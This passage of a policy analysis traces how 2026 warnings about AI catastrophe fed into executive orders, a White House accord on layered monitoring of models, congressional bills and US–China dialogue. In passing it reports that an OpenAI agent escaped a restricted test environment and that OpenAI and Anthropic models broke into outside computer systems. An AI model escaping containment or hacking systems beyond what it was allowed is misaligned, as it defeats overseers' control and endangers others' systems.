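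An official who quotes a warning may not understand it as its author meant it. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind.

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes, government offices that test frontier models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would not release a model.

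The main rival explanation is ChatGPT, which had brought AI to governments' attention a few months before the letters. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and EU governments had agreed to cover general-purpose systems in December 2022, so the pause letter had little influence on that law. Shortly before the letter appeared, Britain had announced a taskforce, intended partly to develop British AI, that later became its safety institute. Executives also had private access to government leaders. Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in May, six days before all three signed the statement on extinction.

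Without the warnings, there would probably still have been hearings and a European law. The summit and the institutes are harder to explain by ChatGPT alone. Officials who responded mainly to ChatGPT tended to worry about familiar problems. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked it for several weeks over privacy. Britain's taskforce shifted its focus towards the risks of frontier models after June 2023, when the government chose Ian Hogarth to run it. Two months earlier, he had called in a *Financial Times* essay for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The warnings therefore probably changed the purpose of an existing body, which is easier than creating a new one.

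A testing office was also a better proposal than a pause, because it cost a government relatively little and did not require companies to stop anything. With a pause, nobody had worked out how to check that laboratories in several countries had stopped training large models.

### The turn at Paris

The favourable moment for warnings ended with the American election of November 2024. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

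Nothing had happened to make AI look safer, so the reversal is good evidence for Kingdon's view that politics alone can close a policy window. But both offices survived under their new names, with staff who knew how to test models, so a warning that leads to a lasting institution can have effects after politicians stop listening to it.

Advocates also turned to state legislatures. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction, co-sponsored a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked experts for advice. A year later he signed a milder law that requires developers of those models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. The people who raised the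 alarm in 2023 had kept a proposal in circulation until a version of it could pass, which is what Kingdon says successful advocates do.

### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration changed its approach before the warnings of July and September 2026. In April, Anthropic said that its model Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software, was too dangerous for general release, and gave access to only a limited group of organisations. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* credits Mythos and a similar OpenAI system with "effectively reshaping the administration's approach to AI policy".

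Officials disagreed about how far to go. An early draft of an executive order would have made government review of new models mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May, Trump abandoned a later draft that included a 90-day review. On 2 June he signed a version that asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before sharing them more widely. The order rules out any compulsory licence. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, still called it a fundamental shift from a hands-off policy.

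In practice, companies may have less choice than the text suggests. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system, even though outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

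A product launch did more to produce the June order than any open letter, although Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos to the public was itself a warning. But officials did not have to rely on a prediction, because the weaknesses the model had found were real and other people could check them. The order was also mainly about cyberattacks, which the government already had agencies to deal with.

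### Statements and promises in September

Amodei's essay of 12 September won immediate support from his rivals, but their statements did not oblige anyone to slow down. According to The New Indian Express, Altman agreed with the essay, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said it pointed "towards the right path forward".

The promise to admit outside evaluators was more substantial. Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic and give independent evaluators the kind of access to its systems that employees have. This promise is fairly easy to check, because the evaluators can say whether they received that access. METR had started work inside Anthropic a month before the essay, so the public warning cannot have caused that visit, though it may have made further visits harder to refuse.

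OpenAI also paused some of its training, which is the closest any company came to what the 2023 signatories wanted. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, Axios reported. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's later statement that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Both pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own systems, and the first came almost four weeks before Amodei's essay, so the company would probably have paused without any public warning.

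World leaders took up the subject at the United Nations the following week, as Aguirre (2026) describes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these statements but complained that they were not yet practical. He asked for licences, liability and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

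### The White House accord

Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". About two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
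2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that managers fix any faults.

The accord is not a law, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company chooses its own auditor, and the text does not specify a method of testing. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

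The accord's most specific demand is that models must not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done that summer. It contains nothing about slowing down, the main request in Amodei's essay. The incidents therefore seem to have shaped the accord's content more than the warnings did. The warnings may have affected its timing, since Trump had an obvious interest in showing that an industry whose leaders were publicly alarmed could police itself.

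According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, specific and timely private warnings were not enough to prevent the hacking.

### Bills in Congress

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist and create a cabinet department to oversee the technology. Sanders openly relies on people who warn about AI. In November he cited Geoffrey Hinton when he renewed his call for a ban, and Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists needed to speak before Congress acted, as Common Dreams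 reported after Alexandr Wang's post.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three less drastic bills that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsor | Who tests the models | Distinctive power |
|---|---|---|---|
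| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A licence before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

The SAFE draft is the best evidence that the 2026 warnings influenced proposed legislation. Amodei had asked for evaluators inside companies and a slower pace, and the draft provides for both. Under it, CAISI could limit the growth of a company's capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated research. The sponsors may have got these ideas from other people, but Hashim and colleagues call the draft the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement.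 Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

The congressional elections of 3 November made some kind of law more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the poll does not show how many of those voters feared losing control of AI. Democrats were already well ahead before Amodei's essay, so the warnings did not create their majority.

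That majority cannot pass a law alone. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in the Senate. Only the SAFE draft had a Republican sponsor at the start of December. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety, but they had not agreed on a bill.

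A scandal at Nvidia has also added to the pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China, and returned 11 days later. Lawmakers fear that advanced chips reached China through her company. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that his testimony made Congress feel more urgency. Senator Elizabeth Warren used it to argue that technology executives cannot police themselves, a conclusion that does not depend on any belief about superintelligence.

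### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future by building it.

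OpenAI suggested perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). For example, a model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as a model that gives each word a probability of 1/4.

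Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but it fits the purpose badly. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly weak language models predicted the next word better than people did, so a perplexity score does not show whether a model is more intelligent than a person in other ways. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they attack a computer network, depending on their later training. OpenAI partly recognises this problem, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

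Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until they do, the post is not a commitment. It still goes further than anything Altman signed in 2023, because he and Brockman accept in principle that superintelligence might never be built.

By early December, then, the year's warnings had been followed by many statements, several promises and no federal law.

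| Action in 2026 | Status in early December | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | In force | Companies may submit models, though in practice they may have little choice |
| Rivals' endorsements of Amodei, September | Statements | Nothing |
| Promises to admit evaluators, September | Voluntary commitments | Nothing enforceable |
| Declaration by 22 countries, 21 September | Statement | Nothing |
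| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary commitment with deadlines | Nothing enforceable |
| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | Statement | Nothing |
| Sanders–Casar, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE | Bills and drafts | Nothing unless Congress passes them |

Without the warnings of that summer and autumn, the June order would still exist, and OpenAI would probably still have paused its training. Some version of the accord would probably exist too, because the government had to respond to the break-ins. A serious proposal in Congress to limit the pace of AI seems much less likely without the warnings.

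The superintelligence statement of October 2025 had famous signatories and a clear demand, but no major incident preceded it, and it led to no comparable burst of activity. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a warning has more effect when officials can connect it with a recent event.

### How alarm helped to found OpenAI

Some people who believed the warnings responded by building AI themselves. In February 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published the warning about humanity's continued existence that Blumenthal later read to him. In May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

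Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges. Google's purchase of DeepMind had alarmed Musk, as had his arguments with Google's co-founder Larry Page, whom he thought careless about the danger of AI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning against building superintelligence, had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

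Some founders of AI companies reasoned that superintelligence was dangerous, that someone would build it anyway, and that they would be more careful than others. Anyone who accepts all three claims has a reason to join the race, and each new company gives the others a reason to hurry. After leaving OpenAI over safety, Anthropic's founders set up their own company in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red" and was rushing out competing products. Musk started xAI in 2023.

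This is strong evidence that alarm can intensify a race, but it does not show how much faster the race became. DeepMind existed before OpenAI, and Google's researchers invented the transformer. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but had not released it to the public. Without OpenAI, similar models would probably have appeared, but perhaps a year or more later and with less pressure to release them. The founders also had motives such as ambition and rivalry, which might have led them into AI even without a fear of extinction.

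The people who founded companies to build a superintelligence first believed that AI was dangerous and that nobody could stop it. The second belief was decisive, since Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also came to believe that AI was dangerous but did not found such companies. A warning that comes with a credible way to stop is therefore less likely to contribute to a race than one that presents superintelligence as inevitable.

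### When two countries race

The same problem arises between states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to ask when two states would each find it in their own interest to stop. In their model, each state either races or pauses. The model assumes that a safe victory has a value of 1, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that the harm from catastrophe, *C*, is greater than the value of winning. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when the loser does just as well, to 1, when the winner takes everything.

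In a simplified version of the argument, the two states are equally capable. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, so pausing is worth 1 − *W*/2 to each. If one secretly races while the other pauses, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, so cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. When the winner takes everything, cheating is better than pausing only if *C* is below about 2.3. When the loser keeps 30% of the value, that threshold falls to about 1.3.

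If a warning persuades both governments that a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race, neither gains by breaking a joint pause. But if one believes the other is racing anyway, it still does better by racing too, provided a second racer adds no further risk. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", because both sides would prefer a pause but neither wants to be the only one to stop.

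In their model, a warning can also backfire, because states are more inclined to race when the winner's advantage (*W*) is large and when they are more certain that superintelligence is possible. Someone who warns that superintelligence will arrive in two years and give its owner power over everyone raises *C*, but also raises *W* and removes doubt. Which effect is stronger depends on what the officials who hear the warning already believe.

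Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, and they cite the open letters and opinion polls as evidence. But these show the views of scientists and the public, and are weak evidence of what the leaders who would decide, in Washington or Beijing, believe. The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers, which have problems with wording. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition.

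The American and Chinese governments' behaviour has been mixed. After the superintelligence statement of October 2025, critics at the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. They argued that if America stopped alone, it would give China an enormous advantage. Trump argued similarly in September 2026 that casting doubt on AI could benefit China. Yet on 25 September, three days after he rejected international governance at the United Nations, his administration announced a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

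The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and they have not agreed to limit anything. But a channel for reporting incidents gives each side some information about what the other is doing, and neither could trust a pause without that information.
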